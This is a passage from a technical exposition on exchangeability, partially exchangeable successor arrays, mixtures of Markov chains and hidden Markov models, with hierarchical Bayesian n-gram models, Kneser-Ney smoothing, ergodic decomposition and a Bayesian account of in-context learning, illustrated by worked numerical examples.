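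His representation theorem extends to this case. Suppose that each group is an infinite sequence. With probability one, the frequencies within every group converge, which gives one random limiting distribution per group. Given these limits, all observations are independent, and those in a group follow that group's distribution. For two coins with probabilities of heads p₁ and p₂, a record with h₁ heads and t₁ tails from the first coin, and h₂ heads and t₂ tails from the second, therefore has probability

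∫ p₁^h₁ (1 − p₁)^t₁ p₂^h₂ (1 − p₂)^t₂ dπ(p₁, p₂)

The static latent is the pair (p₁, p₂), and π is its joint prior. Applying the original theorem to each coin separately would give a prior for each of p₁ and p₂, but not the dependence between them.

Suppose that each coin is equally likely to have a 75% or a 25% chance of landing heads, and that the two coins have the same bias with probability r. If the first coin lands heads three times in a row, the probability of heads on its next toss rises to 0.73. For the second coin, which nobody has tossed yet, the probability of heads is also 0.73 if r = 1, because the two biases are then certain to be the same. It is 0.64 if r = 0.8 and stays at 0.5 if r = 0.5, because the biases are then independent.

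Statisticians call this use of other groups' data "borrowing strength". It helps most when a group has few observations of its own. Fortini and Petrone show that, on average, predictions based on all the groups are at least as close to a group's limiting distribution as predictions based on that group alone. Both converge to the same limit as the group's own data accumulate.

The joint prior can take many forms. If several hospitals give patients the same treatment, and nothing distinguishes the hospitals in advance, one can use a hierarchical prior, which models their success rates as draws from a common distribution that is itself unknown. If the hospitals give different doses, the prior can instead make the rates similar where the doses are similar.

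### The successor array

The successor array of a sequence has a row for each symbol, which lists in order the symbols that followed each visit to it. In 001010, the first 0 leads to 0, the second to 1 and the third to 1, while nothing has yet followed the last 0. Both ones lead to 0. The two other strings with the same first symbol and transition counts give the same entries in a different order:

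| String | Row for 0 | Row for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 001010 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 010010 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 010100 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

We can recover a string from its array by starting at the first symbol, crossing off the first unused entry in its row, moving to the symbol in that entry, and repeating.

With a finite string, some rearrangements end this process early. Fortini and colleagues give the example 00101001101, whose row for 0 is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and whose row for 1 is 0, 0, 1, 0. If we swap the fourth and sixth entries in the row for 0, the path reaches 1 after the row for 1 has run out, leaving the last entry in the row for 0 unused. The resulting string, 0010101101, is one symbol shorter. They proved that this never happens if the last entry in every row stays where it is. The new string then has the same length, first symbol and transition counts as the old one. In an infinite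 sequence that keeps returning to its symbols, the rows have no last entries, so the process can't end early.

De Finetti had suggested characterising mixtures of Markov chains through this array. Diaconis and Freedman used transition counts instead, and Fortini and colleagues proved de Finetti's conjecture in 2002. They showed that a process with a fixed starting symbol is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains if and only if its successor array is partially exchangeable by rows, meaning that reordering finitely many entries within each row does not change the array's distribution.

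The main step of the proof applies de Finetti's representation to a partially exchangeable array. This gives each row x a random distribution Q_x, and the entries are independent given all these distributions. The string 001010 is the same event as a row for 0 that begins 0, 1, 1 and a row for 1 that begins 0, 0. Given Q₀ and Q₁, its probability is therefore Q₀(0) · Q₀(1)² · Q₁(0)², which is the probability that a Markov chain with rows Q₀ and Q₁ assigns to it. Conversely, a recurrent chain with a known transition matrix draws a fresh successor from row x of the matrix on each visit to x, so reordering the entries within a row of the array does not change their joint probability.

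This symmetry is stronger than Markov exchangeability. If a sequence is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … with probability one, it is Markov exchangeable, but its array is not partially exchangeable. The row for 0 has only the entries 0, 1, because the sequence never returns to 0. Fortini and colleagues fill the rest of such rows with a symbol ∂, so the row becomes 0, 1, ∂, ∂, …. Exchanging the first and third entries gives ∂, 1, 0, ∂, …, in which nothing follows the first symbol of the sequence. The original row has probability one and the rearranged row has probability zero, but partial exchangeability requires the two probabilities to be equal.

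The same argument excludes every process that might leave its starting symbol for good. If the process did leave, ∂ would have a long-run frequency of one in that symbol's row. Given this limit, every entry in the row would have to be ∂, including the first, which is impossible because something always follows the first symbol. Partial exchangeability of the array therefore implies recurrence, which the theorem of Diaconis and Freedman must assume separately. Fortini and colleagues proved that partial exchangeability of the array is equivalent to recurrence and Markov exchangeability together.

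They also describe a process that begins with either 0, 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, 0, each with probability one half, and then stays at 2 forever. The row for 0 begins 1, 0, 2 or 0, 1, 2, so the 2 always comes after the 0 and the 1. The end symbol of a text behaves the same way. If every document ends with a full stop, the row for the full stop contains many sentence openings followed by one end symbol. This is another reason to leave the end symbol out.

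According to Fortini and colleagues, the assumption is suitable when the preceding outcome is a relevant attribute of an observation and, once we sort the observations by this attribute, their order in time doesn't matter. To check the second condition in a text, we could list the words that followed "the" and see whether the later part of the list differs systematically from the earlier part. The attribute can also be a class of outcomes. Fortini and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in which each class has one row, so all determiners, for example, could share a row.

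The terminology remains confusing because *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures* (2013) calls the original sequence partially exchangeable when its successor array has the symmetry, even though reordering the sequence itself would generally change its probability.

### Information shared between rows

The rows of the latent transition matrix now correspond to the coins. By Fortini and Petrone's criterion, the rows are independent exactly when the prediction after x depends only on earlier moves out of x. Given the matrix, all entries of the successor array are independent, so the words that followed "a" can affect the prediction after "the" only by changing our beliefs about the matrix. If the rows are independent, those words change our beliefs only about the row for "a", and the prediction after "the" stays the same.

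Suppose a text has mentioned "a zeppelin" five times but has never used "the zeppelin". If the rows are independent, those five occurrences don't raise the probability of "zeppelin" after "the", even though a reader would now expect the word more. A prior with dependent rows can raise that probability.

MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, introduced such a prior for a model in which each word depends on the one before. Like the success rates of the hospitals, the rows are draws from a common distribution. It is a Dirichlet distribution with mean m, a list of word probabilities, and concentration α, which determines how closely the rows resemble m. Given m and α, the probability of word i after word j is

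P(i | j) = (F_ij + α m_i) / (F_j + α)

where F_ij is the number of times i has followed j, and F_j is the number of times anything has followed j. This is the urn rule for Markov chains, with the same initial guess m in every urn. It is also a weighted average of m_i and the observed share F_ij/F_j, in which m_i has weight α/(F_j + α). If α is 10, the common distribution has half the weight after a word with 10 observed successors, and 1% after a word with 990.

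If we knew m and α, the rows would be independent. They are dependent because we have to infer m from all of them. MacKay and Peto chose the values of m and α that made the training text most probable, which approximates averaging over all possible values.

In the hierarchical model, each inferred m_i depends on the number of different words that word i has followed, not simply on how often i occurs. MacKay and Peto illustrate this with an imagined language in which "you see" is a frequent phrase. In their sample, "you" and "see" both occur 11 times, but "see" follows "you" nine times and two other words once each, whereas "you" follows a different word every time. A method that falls back on raw frequencies would give the two words equal probability after a new word. The hierarchical model gives "you" a higher probability because it has followed more different words.

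They trained the model on about two million words from the Canadian Parliament and compared it with the standard method of the time, which mixed word-pair frequencies with single-word frequencies. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely words that would give the same average uncertainty, so lower is better. The two methods were almost equal on the largest test sample, at 79.9 for the hierarchical model and 79.6 for the standard method.

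### From Pitman-Yor processes to Kneser-Ney smoothing

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes* (Teh, 2006) extended this idea in two ways. First, contexts can be several words long, and each borrows from the context left after dropping its earliest word. The distribution after "on the" therefore has the distribution after "the" as its prior mean. The prior mean of the distribution after "the" is the overall distribution of words, which has a uniform distribution over the vocabulary as its own prior mean. Second, a Pitman-Yor process replaces the Dirichlet distribution, which it generalises, and produces more rare words. In a sample of T words from an unlimited vocabulary, the number of different words grows roughly like a power of T, as in real text, instead of like the logarithm of T.

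One can describe the model as a procedure for generating words. Whenever a word has to follow "on the", the procedure either repeats an earlier successor of "on the" or makes a fresh draw from the distribution after "the". That draw may itself be a repeat, or it may require a fresh draw from the overall distribution, and so on. For a given context, let c(w) be the number of times w has followed it, and let t(w) be the number of those occurrences that were fresh draws. Let c and t be the totals over all words. The probability that the next word is w is then

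P(w | context) = [c(w) − d·t(w)] / (θ + c) + [θ + d·t] / (θ + c) · P(w | shorter context)

The first term is the probability of repeating w, and the second is the probability of making a fresh draw and getting w. The discount d, which is at least 0 and less than 1, moves some probability from words already seen in the context to fresh draws. A larger strength θ also makes fresh draws more likely. Each fresh draw counts as one occurrence in the shorter context, while a repeat adds nothing there.

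For example, suppose "on the" has occurred ten times, followed by "floor" six times, "table" three times and "roof" once. Suppose also that each of the three words came from one fresh draw, and let d = 0.5 and θ = 0. The discounts then leave 1.5/10 = 0.15 for the shorter context. If "floor" has probability 0.04 after "the", its probability after "on the" is 5.5/10 + 0.15 · 0.04 = 0.556. If "lamp" has never followed "on the" but has probability 0.02 after "the", it gets 0.15 · 0.02 = 0.003.

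We can't tell from a text which occurrences were fresh draws, so Teh averaged over the possibilities by random simulation. If we instead assume that each distinct word in a context came from exactly one fresh draw, and set θ to 0, the rule becomes interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing. Engineers had developed this method without a Bayesian model, and it was among the best for predicting a word from the few words before it. It subtracts a fixed discount from every positive count and gives the freed probability to the shorter context. In the shorter context, it counts the different longer contexts a word has appeared in, instead of the word's occurrences. In MacKay and Peto's sample, "see" therefore gets three counts in the overall distribution, one for each different word it has followed, while "you" gets 11.

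In the full model, the successors of each context form an exchangeable sequence. Teh, in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Interpolated Kneser-Ney*, uses de Finetti's theorem to infer that they have a latent distribution. Updating the Kneser-Ney approximation's counts after every word breaks this exchangeability. For example, in a single context with d = 0.5 and θ = 0, where the words a and b each have probability 1/2 in the shorter context, the full model assigns probability 1/16 to both (a, a, b) and (a, b, a). The approximation also assigns 1/16 to (a, b, a), but only 3/64 to (a, a, b), because it ignores the possibility that the second a was a fresh draw from the shorter context. A predictor can therefore closely approximate a model with a static latent even though its own distribution over sequences is not a mixture of the same kind.

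Teh compared the methods on news text, using about 14 million words for training and predicting each word from the previous two. The perplexity was 114.3 for the Pitman-Yor model and 116.7 for interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing. A modified version of Kneser-Ney with several discounts did slightly better than both, at 113.6. Replacing the Pitman-Yor processes with Dirichlet distributions raised the Bayesian model's perplexity to 140.5. The two Bayesian models have the same symmetry and the same kind of latent, so the difference in their perplexity is due entirely to the prior over the rows, which the representation theorem does not specify.

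### What these models cannot express

MacKay and Peto, and also Teh, fitted their models to a training corpus and then predicted new text from the resulting probabilities without updating them further. The latent matrix in these models describes the language as a whole. Once the probabilities are fixed, a new document follows a single Markov chain whose states are runs of one or more words. The model has no static latent that varies between documents, such as a topic.

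Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Evaluating Computational Language Models with Scaling Properties of Natural Language*, found a consequence of this in generated text. They trained various models on about two million words of Wikipedia and generated a million words from each. They divided the texts into segments of several thousand words and counted how often each word appeared in each segment. In real text, words come in bursts, so their counts vary more between segments than they would by chance. The Taylor exponent measures this by how fast the standard deviation of a word's count grows with its mean. Independent draws give an exponent of 0.50, and the Wikipedia text had 0.62. The hierarchical Pitman-Yor model had 0.50, the same as Kneser-Ney smoothing and shuffled Wikipedia text, although its vocabulary grew with text length at nearly the right rate. Recurrent neural networks, which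 carry information forward from word to word, reached up to 0.59. The differences were smaller on a corpus of newspaper articles, where real text had an exponent of 0.56.

Continual updating would not by itself create these bursts. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii also generated text from a plain Pitman-Yor process, which ignores context but changes its probabilities after every word, and again the exponent was 0.50. De Finetti's theorem explains this. The process is exchangeable, so it is equivalent to drawing one distribution at the start and then a million independent words from it. Drawing a new distribution for each document would make word counts vary more between documents. Topic models based on the hierarchical Dirichlet process do this by treating each document as a group whose topics come from a shared collection. But the words within each document are exchangeable, so these models ignore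 word order.

Another limitation is how contexts share information. In Teh's model, "on the" and "under the" share the row for "the", but "red" and "blue" share only the overall distribution of words. Learning that "car" often follows "red" therefore does little to help predict what follows "blue". MacKay and Peto recognised a similar problem in their model, which draws all its rows from one Dirichlet distribution, and suggested grouping contexts into types with similar rows. The fixed length of the context is easier to overcome. In *Bayesian Variable Order n-gram Language Model based on Pitman-Yor Processes*, Mochihashi and Sumita let contexts have any length and inferred the appropriate length from the data.

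Even a separate latent matrix for every document would miss changes within the document. In the story about Marta, "kitchen" might often follow "the" while she is upstairs, and "cellar" might replace it after she goes down. If the successor array is partially exchangeable, every order of the entries in the row for "the" is equally likely, so "kitchen" and "cellar" should be mixed throughout the row. Longer contexts would help only if they reached back to the sentence in which she changed rooms.

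## When a mixture is also a hidden Markov model

Marta's move to the cellar calls for an evolving state, which an HMM provides. But many laws can be described both as an HMM and as a mixture, so both descriptions can be right for a given predictor. For exchangeable and partially exchangeable laws, two theorems state when a mixture is also an HMM, and what we can then learn about the static latent from the hidden chain.

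### A hidden state that never moves

We can describe Shalizi's secretly chosen coin as an HMM with two hidden states, one for each coin. The hidden chain starts in either state with probability one half and stays there forever, so its transition matrix is the identity matrix. Each state emits heads with its coin's probability of heads. The same construction works for every countable mixture of independent draws, meaning one whose static latent has finitely many values or values we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The mixing measure becomes the distribution of the starting state, and each component becomes the emission distribution of one state.

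For a mixture of Markov chains, the hidden state must also contain the current symbol, because the next symbol depends on it. Cecilia Prosdocimi and Lorenzo Finesso therefore use pairs of a symbol and a component in *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures*. Suppose that a sequence starts at 0 and then follows one of two chains, each with probability one half. A "sticky" chain repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9, and a "restless" chain repeats it with probability 0.1. The hidden chain has four states and these transition probabilities:

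| From | 0, sticky | 1, sticky | 0, restless | 1, restless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, sticky | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, sticky | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, restless | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1, restless | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each state emits the symbol in its pair. The symbol can change at every step, but the zeros in the table prevent the chain from moving between the sticky and restless states. The hidden state therefore changes over time but stays in the block where it started, and that block is the static latent.

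This construction needs a countable mixture because Prosdocimi and Finesso define an HMM's hidden chain as having at most countably many states. A coin whose bias has a uniform prior would need one frozen state for each of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1.

### From a hidden chain to a mixture

Conversely, suppose that a law is exchangeable and also comes from an HMM. De Finetti's theorem already says that the law is a mixture, so the HMM can only add information about the mixing measure. Dharmadhikari (1964), in *Exchangeable Processes which are Functions of Stationary Markov Chains*, proved that an exchangeable sequence of discrete symbols is a countable mixture of independent draws if and only if it is an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain. A recurrent chain keeps returning to the state it starts in, but it need not visit every state, because the states may fall into several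 classes that the chain never leaves, as in the table above. Dharmadhikari also assumed that the hidden chain was stationary, but Prosdocimi and Finesso found that his proof only requires that the chain have no transient states, which are states it might never return to.

Suppose the hidden chain is recurrent and starts in state s. Each time it returns to s, the process restarts independently of the past, so the visible symbols split into independent stretches with the same distribution. Every run from s therefore has the same long-run symbol frequencies. By de Finetti's theorem, these frequencies are the static latent, so the starting state determines the latent. There are at most countably many starting states, and those in the same class lead to the same frequencies, so the mixture has at most as many components as the hidden chain has classes. If an HMM with ten hidden states has an exchangeable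 law, its static latent has at most ten possible values.

The hidden state can move within its class. Suppose a class has two states that emit a 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, and the chain picks one of them with equal probability at every step. The symbols are then independent draws, each a 1 with probability 0.2, so an observer could never detect the movement. Exchangeability guarantees that any movement within a class is undetectable in this way. Under exchangeability, several symbols have the same joint distribution however far apart they are, and over long gaps a finite chain's starting position within its class becomes irrelevant, at least on average over gaps of different lengths. Prosdocimi and Finesso therefore replace the transition matrix with the long-run average of its powers, in which all rows for the same class are equal.

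Prosdocimi and Finesso prove the corresponding result for mixtures of Markov chains. Take a sequence of discrete symbols with a fixed first symbol, and suppose that its successor array, which lists what followed each visit to each symbol, is partially exchangeable by rows. The sequence is then a countable mixture of Markov chains if and only if it is an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain. If the vocabulary is finite, a finite hidden chain corresponds to a finite mixture. They report that the result also holds under Diaconis and Freedman's definition of partial exchangeability, and for chains of order k.

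The construction with pairs proves one direction. Partial exchangeability of the array implies that the component chains are recurrent, so the combined hidden chain is recurrent too. For the other direction, we start with the HMM and take one row of the array, say the row for 0. One step after each 0, we record the hidden state and the visible symbol. If a 0 ever appears, it appears infinitely often, because the hidden chain keeps returning to the state that emitted it. The recorded pairs form a recurrent Markov chain, and their symbols are the entries of the row, so the row is an HMM with a recurrent hidden chain.

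By assumption the row is also exchangeable, so by Dharmadhikari's theorem it is a countable mixture of independent draws. Its limiting distribution, which is the row for 0 of the latent transition matrix, therefore has at most countably many possible values. The same argument works for every other symbol. Because the vocabulary is finite, the matrix has finitely many rows, so there are at most countably many possible matrices.

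### Freezing the state and letting it switch

The symmetry in these theorems is a real restriction, because most HMMs with a recurrent hidden chain do not have it. Consider two hidden states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start and emit a 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the state is frozen, the law is a mixture of two coins, and every string with four zeros and two ones has the same probability:

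1/2 · (0.8⁴ · 0.2² + 0.2⁴ · 0.8²) = 0.008704

This includes 001010 and 010010, which have the same first symbol and transition counts.

Now let the state stay put with probability 0.9 at each step and switch with probability 0.1. To find the probability of a string, we keep track of two numbers, the joint probabilities of the symbols so far with state A and with state B. After the first 0 they are 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. The hidden chain then takes a step, which changes them to 0.9 · 0.4 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.37 and 0.1 · 0.4 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.13. If the second symbol is also a 0, we multiply by 0.8 and 0.2 and get 0.296 and 0.026. If it is a 1, we multiply by 0.2 and 0.8 and get 0.074 and 0.104. Continuing to the end and adding the two numbers gives

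001010: about 0.008247

010010: about 0.008062

The probabilities differ by about 2%, so the law is not Markov exchangeable and cannot be a mixture of Markov chains, even though its hidden chain is recurrent and has only two states. The third string with these transition counts, 010100, has the same probability as 001010 because it is 001010 written backwards and the hidden chain behaves the same way forwards and backwards in time. A test that compared only those two strings would miss the failure of Markov exchangeability.

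With the frozen state, the covariance between two symbols is 0.09 at every distance, because they always share the same hidden state. With switching, it is 0.09 · 0.8ᵏ for symbols k steps apart, so it falls from 0.072 for neighbours to about 0.01 at ten steps. If the state stays the same with probability q at each step, the covariance is 0.09 · (2q − 1)ᵏ. Exchangeability requires the covariance to be the same at all distances, which happens only if q is 1 or 1/2. When q is 1/2, the process picks the hidden state afresh at every step, and the visible symbols are tosses of a fair coin.

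### Running counts as a hidden state

The rule (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) shows why the theorems require a recurrent hidden chain. Its law is a mixture with a uniform prior, so its static latent, the long-run proportion of ones, has uncountably many possible values. Yet a hidden chain with countably many states can generate the same law. Its hidden state consists of the number r of ones so far, the number s of zeros and the latest symbol. The chain adds 1 to r with probability (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and otherwise adds 1 to s, and each state emits its latest symbol. To produce 1, 0, 0, the counts (r, s) go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). The state must include the latest symbol because each emission in an HMM may depend only on the current hidden state.

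This HMM has countably many states and an exchangeable law, but that law is not a countable mixture. Dharmadhikari's theorem does not apply because r + s grows by 1 at every step, so the chain never returns to any state. The argument about fresh starts fails for the same reason. If the first few draws are mostly ones, they permanently raise the chance of a high long-run proportion of ones.

The counts can be physical objects, such as balls in an urn. *Exchangeable Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1985) discusses the Pólya urn, from which one repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, the chance of drawing red follows the rule above. The urn's contents are a state that changes with every draw, and nobody has chosen a proportion in advance. A second person could instead choose a proportion from the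 uniform distribution, keep it secret as a static latent, and make independent draws with that probability of red. The two procedures give exactly the same law, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

Few urns with changing contents have such a counterpart. Hill and colleagues proved that when the probability of adding a red ball is a fixed function of the current proportion of red, the colours are exchangeable in only three cases: the Pólya urn, independent draws with a constant probability, and sequences in which every ball has the colour of the first. Suppose an urn starts with one red and two black balls, and the probability of adding a red ball equals the proportion of black. Red and then black has probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, while black and then red has probability 1/3 · 3/4 = 1/4. The order affects the probability, so the colours are not exchangeable. The urn's state is still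 a pair of counts, but it is not equivalent to a static latent.

Gerstenberg, Grübel and Hagemann (2016), in *A Boundary Theory Approach to de Finetti's Theorem*, proved that the running counts of an exchangeable sequence over a finite alphabet form a Markov chain. Pasts with the same counts are equally likely, and they remain so when we append the same next symbol to each, so the probability of that symbol depends only on the counts. If Dharmadhikari's condition did not include the word "recurrent", every exchangeable law over a finite alphabet would satisfy it, and the theorem would be false. The same is true of Markov exchangeable laws, whose hidden state can consist of the first symbol and the table of transition counts.

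Gerstenberg and colleagues also connect the two descriptions by following the chain of counts backwards. If 32 draws have produced 5 ones and 27 zeros, the last draw was a one with probability 5/32 under every exchangeable law that allows these counts, because all orders are equally likely. Only the forward probabilities differ between laws, for example between the uniform prior and Shalizi's two coins. As the counts grow, their proportions converge to a limit whose distribution is the mixing measure, and exchangeable laws differ only in this distribution. The static latent is therefore the limit that the evolving state approaches.

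### When the state is the whole history

If nothing restricts the hidden state, a next-token predictor needs no symmetry to be an HMM. Let the hidden state be the whole string so far, such as "the cat sat". The next state adds one word, with the probability that the predictor gives it, and each state emits its last word. This is a Markov chain because the current state contains everything that has happened. There are only countably many finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so every next-token predictor with such a vocabulary is an HMM with countably many hidden states. The chain never returns to a state, because its strings keep getting longer.

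Berbee and Bradley (1982) make the same observation about stationary processes in *A Limitation of Markov Representation for Stationary Processes*, and dismiss the representation as not useful because its states contain the entire past. A state-space description is informative about a process only if it restricts the states, for example by requiring recurrence or a finite number of states.

Vidyasagar's *The Realization Problem for Hidden Markov Models* explains what a finite hidden chain implies for a stationary process. Consider an infinite table with a row for every string u and a column for every string v, where each entry is the probability of u followed by v. With n hidden states, each entry is a sum of n terms, one for each state the chain may be in after u. Each term is the joint probability of u and that state, multiplied by the probability of v from that state. Every row is therefore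 a linear combination of the same n lists of numbers, so the table's rank, its number of linearly independent rows, is at most n.

The uniform-prior urn fails this test for every n. It gives a run of m ones the probability 1/(m + 1), so the part of the table for strings of i ones followed by j ones has the entries 1/(i + j + 1):

| | no ones | 1 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ones | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
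| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

This is the Hilbert matrix, whose rows are linearly independent at every size. The table therefore has infinite rank, so no finite hidden chain can generate the law. For a mixture of two different coins, the table has rank 2.

A finite rank does not guarantee that a finite hidden chain exists. Dharmadhikari and Nadkarni (1970), in *Some Regular and Non-regular Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, extended a counterexample by Fox and Rubin to a class of counterexamples. Vidyasagar also cites a proof by Sontag that it is undecidable whether the rank is finite.

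Berbee and Bradley allowed infinitely many hidden states but required the hidden chain to be irreducible, which means that from any state it can reach every set of states that has positive probability. This excludes a mixture of two different coins, because the chain would have to be able to move from one coin to the other. They also constructed a stationary process with countably many symbols whose past and future become independent exponentially fast as the gap between them grows, and proved that it has no irreducible representation. At each step, the process outputs a random number k and the current value of the kth component process in an infinite list. The kth component never has the same value at two times exactly k steps apart. If the hidden chain were irreducible, the distant past and future would be independent often enough that a forbidden repetition would eventually occur. The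 proof uses an infinite set of symbols, so it does not show whether the same can happen with a language model's finite vocabulary.

Even a small hidden chain may not be the only one that fits a process. Dudley Johnson wrote in the 1970s that finding a Markov representation of a process amounted to finding what causes its behaviour, though he acknowledged in *Representations and Classifications of Stochastic Processes* that a process has many. He also showed there that outside a class he called simple, even the smallest representation need not be unique.

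Uniqueness returns if we require that an observer can compute the state from the past symbols. Another of Shalizi's notebook pages, *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), gives the construction. Two histories are equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities for the entire future, and each class of equivalent histories is one state. The old state and the new symbol determine the next state, so an observer can discard the history. Any other state computed from the past that predicts equally well must make at least these distinctions.

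Under the uniform prior, two histories are equivalent only if they have the same r and s, so the running counts are the smallest state of this kind. For Shalizi's two coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough, because it determines the odds between the coins. That difference can take infinitely many values. The frozen chain has only two states because its state is the identity of the coin, which is not a function of the tosses so far. An observer who uses the chain has to keep a probability for each coin, and this belief state takes a different value for each difference between heads and tails.

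## Telling the fixed part from the changing part in a general process

Many laws have none of the symmetries in the theorems so far but are still stationary, meaning that shifting the whole sequence does not change its distribution. For example, "the cat sat" is as likely to be words 1 to 3 as words 501 to 503. Reordering the words can change their probability, but for infinite sequences, stationarity is enough to separate a static latent from an evolving state.

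### Ergodic components

In a stationary process, the long-run frequency of every string converges with probability one. In *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, Dębowski (2017) calls the process ergodic if these limits are the same in every run. Tossing a single known coin is an ergodic process. When the coin is secretly chosen, as in Shalizi's example, the process is not ergodic, because the frequency of heads settles at 75% in some runs and 25% in others.

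According to the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary law is a mixture of ergodic laws, and only one mixing measure ν produces it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ F(x₁, …, xₙ) dν(F)

Each F is an ergodic component of the law. As in de Finetti's theorem, the complete infinite sequence determines the latent. The latent is the list of long-run frequencies of all strings, which equal the strings' probabilities under the component that generated the sequence. If the law is exchangeable, each component is a sequence of independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the decomposition is de Finetti's.

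The theorem has a much weaker assumption than de Finetti's and a weaker conclusion. A component can have any structure, as long as it does not split further into different stationary laws. The component is the static latent, and any hidden variable that changes over time within it is an evolving state. If the law is ergodic, there is only one component, so the static latent is trivial.

### Two closed groups of hidden states

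The previous section described a hidden chain whose two states emit a 1 with probabilities 0.2 ("low") and 0.8 ("high"). Suppose this chain has two versions. The slow version stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the fast version with probability 0.1. A fair coin picks the version, which is equally likely to start in low or high. Like the sticky and restless chains, the two versions together form one hidden chain with four states in two closed groups.

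Each group is an ergodic component, so the group is the static latent and the position within it, low or high, is the evolving state. We can tell which group is active by counting pairs of neighbouring symbols, which are equal 64.4% of the time in the slow group and 35.6% in the fast group. Counting single symbols wouldn't work, because both groups produce ones half the time in the long run.

An observer has to infer both the group and the position within it. Ray, Riechers and Shai, who have also looked for such beliefs inside trained transformers, explain how the belief state divides. It consists of a weight for each group and, for each group, a belief about the current state if that group is the active one. Since the chain never crosses between groups, Bayes' rule updates each group's part as if the other did not exist, and only the final rescaling connects them. In our example this gives:

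| Symbols so far | Probability of the slow group | Probability of low, if slow | Probability of low, if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 000 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

As the sequence continues, the probability of the slow group converges to 0 or 1, but the probabilities of low and high never stop changing.

Ray and colleagues consider the training data of language models nonergodic for the same reason. A text that begins "Do not make" might be a comment on Reddit or part of an instruction manual. The source is fixed from the start, and the words that follow gradually reveal it.

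### A concept that fixes the transition matrix

*An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) models documents with both kinds of hidden variable. Generating a document starts with drawing a concept θ from a prior. The concept determines the transition matrix of an HMM, which produces the whole document. For example, the concept might be the format of a short biography, in which a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. The concept is a static latent, while the HMM's hidden state moves from one part of the format to the next.

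Xie and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, language models' ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. One of their prompts is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". In their model, all the examples share one concept θ*, but each starts from a freshly drawn hidden state, and a delimiter such as a line break separates them. Such a prompt is unlikely to occur as a document, because biographies rarely go straight from a nationality to another person's name.

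Their main theorem is that, as the number of examples grows, the predictor's most probable answer becomes the most probable one under θ*. It assumes the following:

- The predictor has learned the distribution of the training documents exactly.
- The prior covers a family of concepts that includes θ*.
- Under θ*, the hidden chain can start in any state and can move from any state to any other in one step. Some state can emit each token.
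- Certain hidden states always emit the delimiter, and no other states ever do. There are also limits on how much the probability of reaching these states can vary between concepts.
- The starting states of the examples have nearly the same distribution as the states that follow a delimiter under θ*.

The last requirement is that the examples distinguish θ* from every other concept θ. If each example has k tokens, this means that

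KL₂(θ*‖θ) + ⋯ + KLₖ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

where KLⱼ is the average evidence that the jth token of an example provides for θ* over θ. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. They do not grow with k, so longer examples make the condition easier to meet.

The theorem assumes a static latent, so it gives no reason to believe that real documents have one. The ergodic decomposition also might not apply to this model, because Xie and colleagues do not require the hidden chain to start in its long-run distribution, and so the distribution of the documents need not be stationary.

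### Choosing among mixtures

Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, found a way to single out a static latent without assuming stationarity. They started from the observation that every law can be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways. An earlier version of the paper, *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (1997), illustrates this with three descriptions of the same law, that of a coin whose probability of heads has a uniform prior. The obvious description has one component for each possible bias. At one extreme, the whole law is a single component, so there is nothing to draw. At the other, there is one component for each infinite sequence of heads and tails, so drawing the latent determines every toss.

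Jackson and colleagues impose two requirements on a mixture. One is that it must be sufficient for prediction, meaning that once the component is known, the past doesn't help to forecast the distant future. The single-component description fails this test because a long run of heads raises the probability of heads at every later toss. Splitting the biases at one half also fails, because the tosses still give information about the bias within each half.

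The mixture must also be learnable, meaning that someone who knows only the overall law and watches the process for long enough must eventually make nearly the same forecasts as someone who was told the component. This rules out the description with one component per sequence, because no amount of observation lets us forecast the next toss of a coin with certainty. Only the description by biases meets both requirements.

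The word "distant" in the first requirement separates the static latent from the evolving state. Suppose we know the transition matrix of a Markov chain that can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle. Learning its current state would improve our forecast for the next step but would barely change a forecast for a thousand steps ahead. The matrix alone is therefore enough to predict the distant future, so the current state does not belong in the static latent.

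Some laws have no description that meets both requirements. Jackson and colleagues construct an example by spreading infinitely many coins, with independent unknown biases, over the tosses. They use the first coin at tosses 1, 4, 27, 256 and so on, the second at similarly sparse places among the remaining tosses, and likewise for the others. However long we watch, a substantial share of future tosses will use coins we have never seen, so a forecaster who knows all the biases will always have an advantage over us.

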